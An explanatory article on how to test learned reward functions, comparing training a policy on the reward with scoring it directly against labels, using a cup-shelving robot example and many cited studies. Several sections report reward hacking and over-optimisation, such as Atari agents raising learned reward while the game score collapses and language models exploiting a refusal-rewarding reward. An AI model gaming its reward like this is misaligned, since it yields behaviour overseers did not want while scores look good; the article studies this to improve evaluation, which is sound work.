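# Testing a learned reward function: training a policy on it versus measuring its accuracy, for one goal and for many

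## Learned rewards, goals and the two ways of testing them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. A programmer can write this rule in a line or two for a board game, but nobody knows how to write it out in full for tidying a kitchen or answering a question helpfully. Researchers therefore fit a function to human judgements or other data and use it to score the agent's behaviour. This function is called a learned reward function, or reward model.

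An agent trained on a learned reward function can pick up the function's mistakes, so anyone who has such a function must decide whether it is good enough to use. According to *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), one would ideally know that a learned reward fails to reflect human preferences before training an agent on it, and certainly before deploying that agent. One way to check is to train an agent on the function and judge what the agent does. The other main way is to compare the function's scores with correct ones, without training an agent.

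### A robot arm and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment. In this example there are three states, with the cup on the table, in the gripper or on the shelf. An *action* a is what the arm does next, such as reaching, lifting or waiting, and it leads from state s to the next state s'. A *trajectory* τ is the full record of one attempt, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on.

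The *true reward* R expresses what the arm's owner wants. Here it pays 10 for the step that puts the cup on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other step. The *return* of a trajectory adds up its rewards:

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an arm that grasps the cup and then shelves it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An arm that misses on its first try and needs one more step earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and an arm that never touches the cup earns 0.

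A *policy* π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network. Because the policy or the world may involve chance, its quality is an average: J(π) is the expected return over the trajectories that π produces. The optimal policy π* has the highest J. *Regret* is the true reward lost by using some other policy instead:

Regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π)

The policy that fumbles once has a regret of 0.9, and the idle policy has a regret of 9. Both J's in this formula use the true reward, even when the policy learned from a different one, so regret is the natural measure of the damage a faulty learned reward does. The true reward is usually available as code in a simulation, but elsewhere people have to estimate it from labels.

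### Where learned rewards come from

One way to learn a reward function is from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best choice.

A reward function can also be learned from comparisons, in which a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes the standard assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's return minus B's. For the direct arm and the fumbling arm, d is 0.9, so the person would pick the direct one about 71% of the time. Learning adjusts the reward function until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded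 choices.

Labels for success or progress are a third source. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that take a video of a robot's whole attempt and output a progress score from 1 to 5.

These data rarely identify a single reward function. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces this observation to early work on the subject. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves, and some remains even with unlimited data. They also explain when this ambiguity is harmless. Someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

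### Different numbers, same behaviour

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If the reward for shelving the cup rises from 10 to 100 and every other reward is also multiplied by 10, the best policy stays the same.

A less obvious one is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and define a new reward:

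R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For the cup, let Φ be 4 on the table, 10 in the gripper and 0 on the shelf.

| Step | R | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| table → table | 0 | 3.6 − 4 | −0.4 |
| table → gripper | 0 | 9 − 4 | 5 |
| gripper → gripper | 0 | 9 − 10 | −1 |
| gripper → table | 0 | 3.6 − 10 | −6.4 |
| gripper → shelf | 10 | 0 − 10 | 0 |

Under R', all three arms' returns are exactly 4 lower than before, and 4 is the potential of the starting state. This holds even though R' looks like the reward for a different job, since it gives 5 for picking the cup up and nothing for shelving it. The direct arm's return falls from 9 to 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, and the fumbling arm's falls from 8.1 to −0.4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.1. The idle arm loses 0.4 at every step forever, so its return falls from 0 to −4.

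This happens because each step adds γΦ(s') and the next step subtracts it again. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy has no influence on where it starts, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) points out. If starting states vary, the shift is −Φ(s₀) averaged over them. It is still the same for every policy, so the order of policies does not change, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. Comparisons cannot reveal the change either, because the direct and the fumbling arm still differ by 0.9 and the labeller still picks the direct one 71% of the time.

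The potential has to be zero at the end of an attempt. If Φ(shelf) is −20 instead, the direct arm's return falls to −11.2 while the idle arm's stays at −4, so the best policy is to leave the cup alone.

The subtraction matters just as much. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. Adding a plain bonus of 5 for every grasp to the true reward creates the same problem in the cup example. An arm that picks the cup up and puts it back forever earns 26.3, compared with 14 for an arm that does the job. Under R', putting the cup back carries a penalty of 6.4, so repeating the loop loses reward. Ng and colleagues traced such bugs to bonuses that do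 not have the potential form. They also proved that any change to the reward other than a potential-based bonus or positive rescaling can lead to worse policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent when rescaling and shaping together turn one into the other. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics. If the environment is fixed, reward can also be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the optimal policies, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, if a grasp slips half the time, a reward of 4 for every attempt has the same effect as a reward of 8 for a successful grasp and 0 for a slip. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*,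 use a theorem showing that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by rescaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution.

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies, but an algorithm may find those policies faster with one reward than with another. Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make the search easier or harder. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several common algorithms, adding the potential to a learner's initial value estimates leads to the same updates as giving it the shaped reward.

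The raw numerical difference between two reward functions is therefore a poor test. R' is equivalent to R, yet differs from it by 4.56 on average over the five steps in the table. A useless reward of zero everywhere differs from R by only 2. A reward of −0.1 for shelving the cup and 0 otherwise differs by 2.02, less than half as much as R', even though its optimal policy is never to shelve the cup. Skalse and colleagues give the general form of this problem. Multiplying R by a large positive constant moves it arbitrarily far from R without reordering any policies, while a tiny positive multiple of R and its negative are arbitrarily close together but order the policies in opposite ways. A sensible comparison has to ignore the harmless differences, for instance by looking only at the order of the scores or by using a distance built on reward equivalence.

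### One reward function for many goals

The arm has had only one task so far. A household robot would have hundreds, and writing or fitting a separate reward function for each would be impractical. A *goal-conditioned reward* R(s, a, s', g) also takes the goal g as an input, so one function covers a family of tasks. A specific goal, such as "put the cup on the shelf", is a *goal instantiation*.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm had to move an object to a target position. Each goal was a yes-or-no test on states that checked whether the object was within a fixed distance of the target. The reward was 0 if it was and −1 if it wasn't. Each target position defines a separate goal, and a push that fails for one target succeeds for the target where the object came to rest.

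That reward didn't have to be learned, because the simulator supplies the object's position. Rewards are harder to specify for goals stated in words. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on instructions paired with finished arrangements of blocks. One of their tasks had 990 possible instructions, like "put a red circle above a blue square", and many arrangements satisfy each one. The wording doesn't specify whether "above" means directly above or merely higher up. The researchers chose directly above, and the model had to learn this from the examples.

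Goals can take other forms too. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that most robot reward models of this kind take the goal as language, which is convenient but can leave physical details unspecified. A picture of the desired result specifies more of those details, but a change of camera angle may cause the model to make errors. A goal written as program code is precise, but it relies on variables that are available in a simulator and usually not in a real kitchen.

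For a language model, the prompt serves as g and the response is the behaviour. A score for the response alone would be meaningless, because "Paris" is the right answer to only some questions. A reward model for a chat assistant is in this sense a goal-conditioned reward with one goal instantiation per prompt.

With many goals, performance becomes an average over goals as well as trajectories. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the expected discounted reward when the goal comes from a distribution p(g), and does not assume that the learner has access to that distribution. If a reward function is right for 297 goals and badly wrong for three, the average regret may hardly change, even though the robot does the wrong thing for anyone who needs one of those three.

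### The two tests

*Evaluation by training* means training a policy on the learned reward as it stands, running the policy, and judging its behaviour by the true reward or by human opinion. Gleave and colleagues call this the "rollout method" and describe it as the usual practice in earlier work. It tests behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about, but only in one environment, and it often takes a lot of computation. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. A learned reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so it passes the test. If A is closed off, however, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

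*Direct evaluation* tests the learned reward without training a policy on it. The tester computes the learned reward on a set of situations or trajectories and compares the results with true rewards or labels. Part of designing the test is choosing the *coverage distribution*, the distribution from which the test cases are drawn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used direct evaluation for simulators of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, where training any policy takes a lot of computation and a single insulin episode runs to 5,760 steps. They ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They consider this a strong measure if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough, because it checks the ranking of all of them, whereas training a policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. Skalse and colleagues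 argue that accuracy on a test set supports the reward only on that set's distribution, and that optimising the reward shifts behaviour away from it.

Training a policy on a learned reward shows how the policy behaves in one setting, while measuring the reward's accuracy checks its scores on chosen examples. The two tests can disagree. A reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and an accurate measure of progress may still be too sparse, noisy or slow to train with. How well accuracy predicts the result of training is therefore an empirical question, and it matters a great deal when there are hundreds of goals and training a policy for each is impractical.

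## Training a policy on the learned reward

Most people who design reward functions judge them by the behaviour of agents trained on them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners about their most recent reward function. Eighteen had watched the agent's behaviour after training, and only two had scored example trajectories. Training an agent is an appealing test because anyone can look at the resulting behaviour. But that behaviour depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward, so it takes some care to tell which of them caused a good or bad result.

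### The procedure

The tester first freezes the learned reward, so that no new labels can correct it during the test, and chooses a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and a training budget. The tester then trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward, and repeats this with several seeds, the random starting points of a run. Each finished policy makes several fresh attempts without further learning, and the tester adds up the true reward it earns.

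That total means little on its own. Regret compares it with the return of the best possible policy, but finding that policy is infeasible in the insulin, traffic and pandemic simulators that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used. A practical substitute is a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget. Suppose the best possible return is 9, arms trained on the true cup reward average 8.5, and arms trained on the learned reward average 6.5. The arms trained on the learned reward have a regret of 2.5, but the algorithm would have lost 0.5 even with the true reward, so only 2 points of the loss are due to the learned reward.

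Outside simulations, there is no true reward function to score the policy, so people judge it instead. Their judgements can share the faults of the training labels. For example, if the labellers watched a robot arm through a single camera and approved attempts where the cup only seemed to be on the shelf, the learned reward will give such attempts high scores, and judges using the same camera will approve them too.

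### Good rewards that fail and bad rewards that pass

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it. Training on the true reward shows how often the algorithm fails, because the reward can't be at fault. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) did this in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About 30% of runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed to learn to swing up a pendulum. A tester who ran PPO with one seed on that task would have about a 30% chance of rejecting a perfect reward.

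Running more seeds doesn't always help. On 26 of the 48 tasks in one standard collection, even PPO's 95th-percentile run averaged less than 200 points out of a possible 1,000. TD-MPC, which also learns to predict its environment, fell below 200 on 17 of the tasks.

The opposite mistake is the false positive, as with the reward that ranked A, C, B for a user who prefers A, B, C. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, and the learned ones are 10, 0 and 5. The agent's regret is 0 while A is open and 5, the maximum possible, once A is closed. Extra seeds or longer training would not expose the error, because every well-trained agent heads for A and never has to choose between B and C. The tester has to close A or otherwise change the environment, as Gleave and colleagues did with a maze.

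A policy may also pass because it could nearly do the task already. This is a particular risk with language models, because they start from a trained model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about the answers, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The gains were small or negative for two other model families, and they largely vanished on a newer test.

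Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved the model. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Another is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. In any case, a training run on random rewards is a sensible control, because if it does nearly as well as a run on the learned reward, the improvement is not evidence for the learned reward.

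### Reading the two returns together

A low true return does not show whether the reward or the optimiser failed. The tester can learn more by also measuring the *learned return*, the total that the same policy earns under the learned reward.

| | High true return | Low true return |
|---|---|---|
| High learned return | The reward works in this environment. It may still be wrong about situations the policy never reaches. | The reward is faulty, and the optimiser has found the fault. |
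| Low learned return | The policy is good for some other reason, such as skill it had before training. Stronger optimisation may make it worse. | The optimiser failed, so the reward remains untested. |

The cup reward with a bonus of 5 for every grasp can produce three of these results. An idle arm earns 0 under both rewards, which indicates a failed optimiser. An arm that keeps picking the cup up and putting it back has a learned return of 26.3 and a true return of 0, so the reward is faulty. An arm that shelves the cup has a true return of 9, but its learned return is 14, far below the 26.3 available. This result belongs in the bottom left cell, since the arm does well only because training has not yet found the loop of repeated grasps.

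To decide what counts as a high learned return, the tester can take the policy trained on the true reward and score it with the learned reward. If this policy earns more learned reward than the one trained on the learned reward, the optimiser has missed a better solution, and the run is not evidence against the learned reward. If it earns less learned reward but more true reward, the learned reward ranks the two policies wrongly, which is a fault in the reward whatever the algorithm. The check can still mislead. An arm trained on the true cup reward also scores 14 with the grasping bonus, so 14 looks like a high score until longer training finds the loop.

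Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, separated failures of the learned reward from failures of policy training in nine video games. They learned rewards from comparisons that a program labelled using the game score, froze the reward from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the return under the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The agent was clearly optimising the reward it was given, so the fault lay in the reward. Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*.

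Reward hacking still occurs in current models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using a hand-written reward that checked only the structure of its answers. The reward kept rising, while a stronger model's rating of the answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale.

### The policy trained alongside the reward

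Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. The policy acts, people compare samples of its latest behaviour, the reward model learns from the new labels, and the policy trains further. The policy learns from a series of rewards, each corrected in response to what it had just been doing. Another policy trained only on the final reward may not learn to behave well, so the first policy's good behaviour does not show that the final reward is good.

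The Atari experiments had already shown this. In the three games where the new agent failed, the original agent had done much better while labels were still coming in, because the labeller could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Training on the finished reward did not produce a significantly better agent than the original process in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward should make learning easier.

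McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler* and a policy trained afresh on the frozen reward the *relearner*. Their first task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. They varied how long the sampler trained in total, up to 8 million steps, but each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons by a simulated labeller. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

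Samplers that trained for longer earned more true reward, but their relearners earned less. A tester who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the rewards that were worst for training a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the choice of examples is the cause. With 8 million steps of sampler training, most of the compared clips showed an agent already running well, whereas with 1 million steps the clips covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. A relearner performs poorly at first, and a reward model trained on few comparisons of poor behaviour can't guide it much.

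Their second experiment shows the cause more clearly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons covered the outside, and the reward network gave some outside squares high scores by accident. Over 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward networks instead of using one, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' performance barely changed. Averaging cancels some of the accidental errors, so an outside square is less likely to score higher than the inside.

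Poor optimisation can't explain these failures, because the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward. They could do this directly, without trial and error, because the grid is small.

In a 10 × 10 grid with one rewarding corner, however, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners, even though the learned reward, measured directly, moved away from the true one after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards were simple and that averaging networks may not solve the problem in larger systems.

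How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Someone who plans to keep only the sampler needs to test only the sampler. A reward that will be used on a different robot, with a stronger algorithm or to train policies for other goals has to pass the test with a relearner.

### The same rewards under different algorithms

Testers often want to know which of several rewards is best. Booth and colleagues investigated whether the answer depends on the training algorithm. They used hand-written rewards rather than learned ones, in a task small enough that they could test thousands of rewards.

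In this task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent lives on a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The true reward counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Each candidate reward consists of four numbers, one for every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose each number from nine values and removed the obviously wrong rewards, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning and ranked the rewards by the true reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

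They also compared four algorithms using 107 expert-written rewards that describe the task correctly at least in its easier layouts. Three of the algorithms use neural networks and take longer to train.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship.

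| What changed | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that, leaving ties aside, the two settings rank about 53 or 54 pairs in every 100 in the same order, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. The score from a single reward could vary greatly with the algorithm. One reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and 30 further runs confirmed a large gap.

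These figures probably overstate the problem for someone testing a learned reward. Many of the 5,196 rewards don't describe the task correctly, and for those a new discount can change which behaviour is optimal, so part of the disagreement isn't caused by the optimiser. The score covers all of training, so it penalises rewards that lead to slow learning even if the final policy is good. Averages of ten runs are also noisy, which pushes τ towards zero, and the figures come from a single small task. Still, changing the learning rate, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, reshuffled the ranking almost as much as changing the discount did.

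Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for this task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could see the true score of every agent they trained. Of the submitted rewards, 83% were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were correct when they were in opposite corners. Like the A, C, B reward, one participant's reward passed in one environment and failed in another. It gave 0.5 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. The policy that maximized this reward still went to eat when the food was nearby, but stayed at the water when the food was far away.

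The researchers then retrained agents on all the rewards that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. These results show that a reward chosen by training with one set-up may do poorly with another. They don't prove that the participants chose badly for their own set-ups, because the researchers didn't match the retraining to the algorithms and settings each participant had picked.

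### When the result can be trusted

Training a policy on a learned reward is most trustworthy as a test when the chosen algorithm reliably learns the task from the true reward and does not learn it from a random one. Otherwise, the policy may fail because of the optimiser or succeed for reasons unrelated to the learned reward.

The tester should also use the algorithm and settings planned for later training, or try several. Yao and colleagues tested three algorithms on the same deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal and subtracted 1 point for any other answer. With a model of 2 billion parameters, RLOO and DAPO led the model to exploit the reward in about 67% of its answers. GRPO's rate stayed between 48% and 53% at every model size. With 8 billion parameters, DAPO's rate fell to 45.5%, the lowest of the three. A weak or slow optimiser can make a bad reward look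 safer than it is, so the test should optimise the reward at least as strongly as later training will.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that results from only a few configurations can depend more on which hyperparameters researchers tried than on which seeds they used. Among the best quarter of configurations, hyperparameters and seeds caused about the same amount of variation. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that rankings of algorithms also change with the environment and the length of training.

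The number of runs has to suit the size of the difference. If Δ is the difference in true return that the tester wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs, the usual calculation (5% significance, 80% power) gives the number of seeds needed for each reward:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, σ was about 0.05. At that σ, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per reward, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 44, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

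Testing one policy on more examples doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning, and trained with each reward three times. With the plain reward, their measure of that dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. With the bonus, the results were 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063, so the difference between the rewards was smaller than the spread between runs.

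Changing only the seed can also understate how much results vary. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated training with three fresh batches of data and eight seeds for each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data and from unexplained differences between runs. In the hardest setting, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, so hardly any scored near the average. To judge a reward-learning method, a tester should therefore also learn the reward several times, as McKinney and colleagues did with ten rewards and five relearners for each.

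The test environments have to include the changes that will occur when the reward is used, and whoever judges the policy should have information that the original labellers lacked.

Comparing reward functions by training policies on them takes many runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten seeds, or 540 runs for each reward function, so that the comparison didn't depend on one lucky setting. The neural-network agents in Booth and colleagues' small grid each took 3 to 11 minutes to train. At that speed, 540 runs would take 27 to 99 hours of computing for one reward function and one goal.

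## Scoring the reward against labelled examples

Direct evaluation avoids those training runs by comparing the learned reward's scores with known labels. There are several ways to make the comparison, and the choice can change which reward ranks first.

### Five attempts and three rewards

Suppose a person watches five attempts to put the cup on the shelf and gives each a label from 0 to 10. The table shows the return of each attempt under three learned rewards, U, V and W.

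| Attempt | Label | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stays on the shelf | 10 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Cup reaches the shelf's edge and falls | 8 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Arm lifts the cup and drops it | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Arm knocks the cup over | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Arm does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| **Ranking accuracy** | | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| **Kendall's τ-b** | | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
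| **ROC-AUC** | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the learned score r̂ᵢ and the label yᵢ over n examples:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |r̂ᵢ − yᵢ|

U has the smallest error, but it is the only one of the three that gives its highest score to a failure. An arm trained on U would learn to leave the cup on the edge. Mean absolute error ignores the order of the scores and depends on their scale. Doubling every score in V, for example, cuts its error from 2.8 to 0.6. The measure makes sense only when the reward and the labels share a fixed scale, such as progress from 1 to 5.

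*Ranking accuracy* is the fraction of pairs put in the right order. Five attempts make ten pairs. U gets one wrong and V gets none wrong, so U scores 90% and V scores 100%, even though U has the lower mean absolute error. Ranking accuracy doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. If U had swapped the two worst attempts instead of the two best, it would still have scored 90%, but the arm would have learned the right behaviour. W's ranking accuracy is 40% because it gives all four failures the same score, and ties count as wrong here.

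Kendall's τ, which Booth and colleagues used to compare their rankings, is a *rank correlation*. Without ties, it is twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. The τ-b version adjusts for ties. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), a paper on reward models for robot arms, uses Kendall's τ to compare human partial-credit labels with the average reward over each attempt. The average does not show when the reward rose and fell. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that some models are good at picking out good attempts but rarely lower the score when the robot undoes its progress.

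Many learned rewards only have to decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Precision* is the share of attempts marked as successes that really succeeded, and *recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the detector marks:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)  Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts successes marked as successes, FP counts failures marked as successes, and FN counts successes marked as failures. Precision leaves out missed successes and recall leaves out false alarms, so testers often combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be badly misleading. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. With one judging method, GPT-5-mini identified no successes, yet its accuracy on the macOS tasks was 79.2% because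 most of those attempts had failed.

*ROC-AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. U scores the one successful attempt above three of the four failures, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. W has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 even though it doesn't distinguish a near miss from doing nothing, because the measure doesn't depend on the order among failures. Nor does it depend on the threshold above which an attempt counts as a success. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.965 on 279 robot attempts, but getting a yes-or-no reward from such a model still requires choosing a threshold, which affects precision and recall.

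### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A person who can't put a number on each attempt may still be able to say which of two is better. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, compares such preferences with the order that the reward's returns give to the same pairs. It is Kendall's τ-b:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. For W, P is 4, Q is 0, X is 6 and Y is 0, so TAC is 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63. U scores higher, at 0.80, even though training on W would get the arm to shelve the cup and training on U would not.

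TAC can also use comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories, which can reveal errors that comparisons between single trajectories miss. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order. But a driver who crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0, while most people would prefer the parked car. Adding this driver makes six pairs, five of which the reward ranks correctly, so TAC falls from 1 to 0.67.

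Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose TAC over training policies partly because training in their simulators was slow and finding optimal policies was infeasible. They also aimed for rewards that match what people want, which TAC measures directly, rather than rewards that are easy to train with. In the insulin simulator, a reward function that a language model wrote from a realistic description of one objective had a TAC of 0.27. Their own method, which learned a reward from a language model's preferences based on the same description, achieved 0.85.

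All their trajectories began in the same state, which matters because potential shaping can reverse the order of trajectories with different starts. Under the true cup reward, an arm that starts with the cup already in its gripper earns 10 and an arm that starts with the cup on the table earns 9. Under the shaped reward R', they earn 0 and 5. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour, but TAC would count this pair of trajectories as a disagreement.

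Two small user studies suggest that TAC helps people find rewards that train well. In the first, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw each reward's TAC. In the second, from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target 63% of the time for the six people who saw TAC and 20% for the five who didn't. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

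### Why precision falls when successes are rare

Suppose a success detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly rejects 90% of failures. Its precision also depends on the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts that succeed | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
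| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

Every row uses the same detector, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.9 as a yes-or-no score. But a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, as a weak policy might at the start of training, would receive 99 of its 108 rewards for failures. To reach 90% precision at that success rate with the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

A reward function's published precision can therefore be much higher than its precision on a new policy's attempts. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from 700 successes and 709 failures. GPT-5, judging from the last two screenshots of each attempt, had a precision of 89.7% and a recall of 59.9%, which implies that it accepted about 7% of the failures. If its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 50% for an agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts and 8% for one that succeeds in 1%.

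A policy can still learn from a detector with low precision. With the 90% detector, a policy with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so better policies still earn more. If the errors are random, they add noise and slow learning. A detector that keeps accepting the same kind of failure is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that failure. For example, *Robometer* (2026) reports that in cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot handled an object other than the bowl it was supposed to move.

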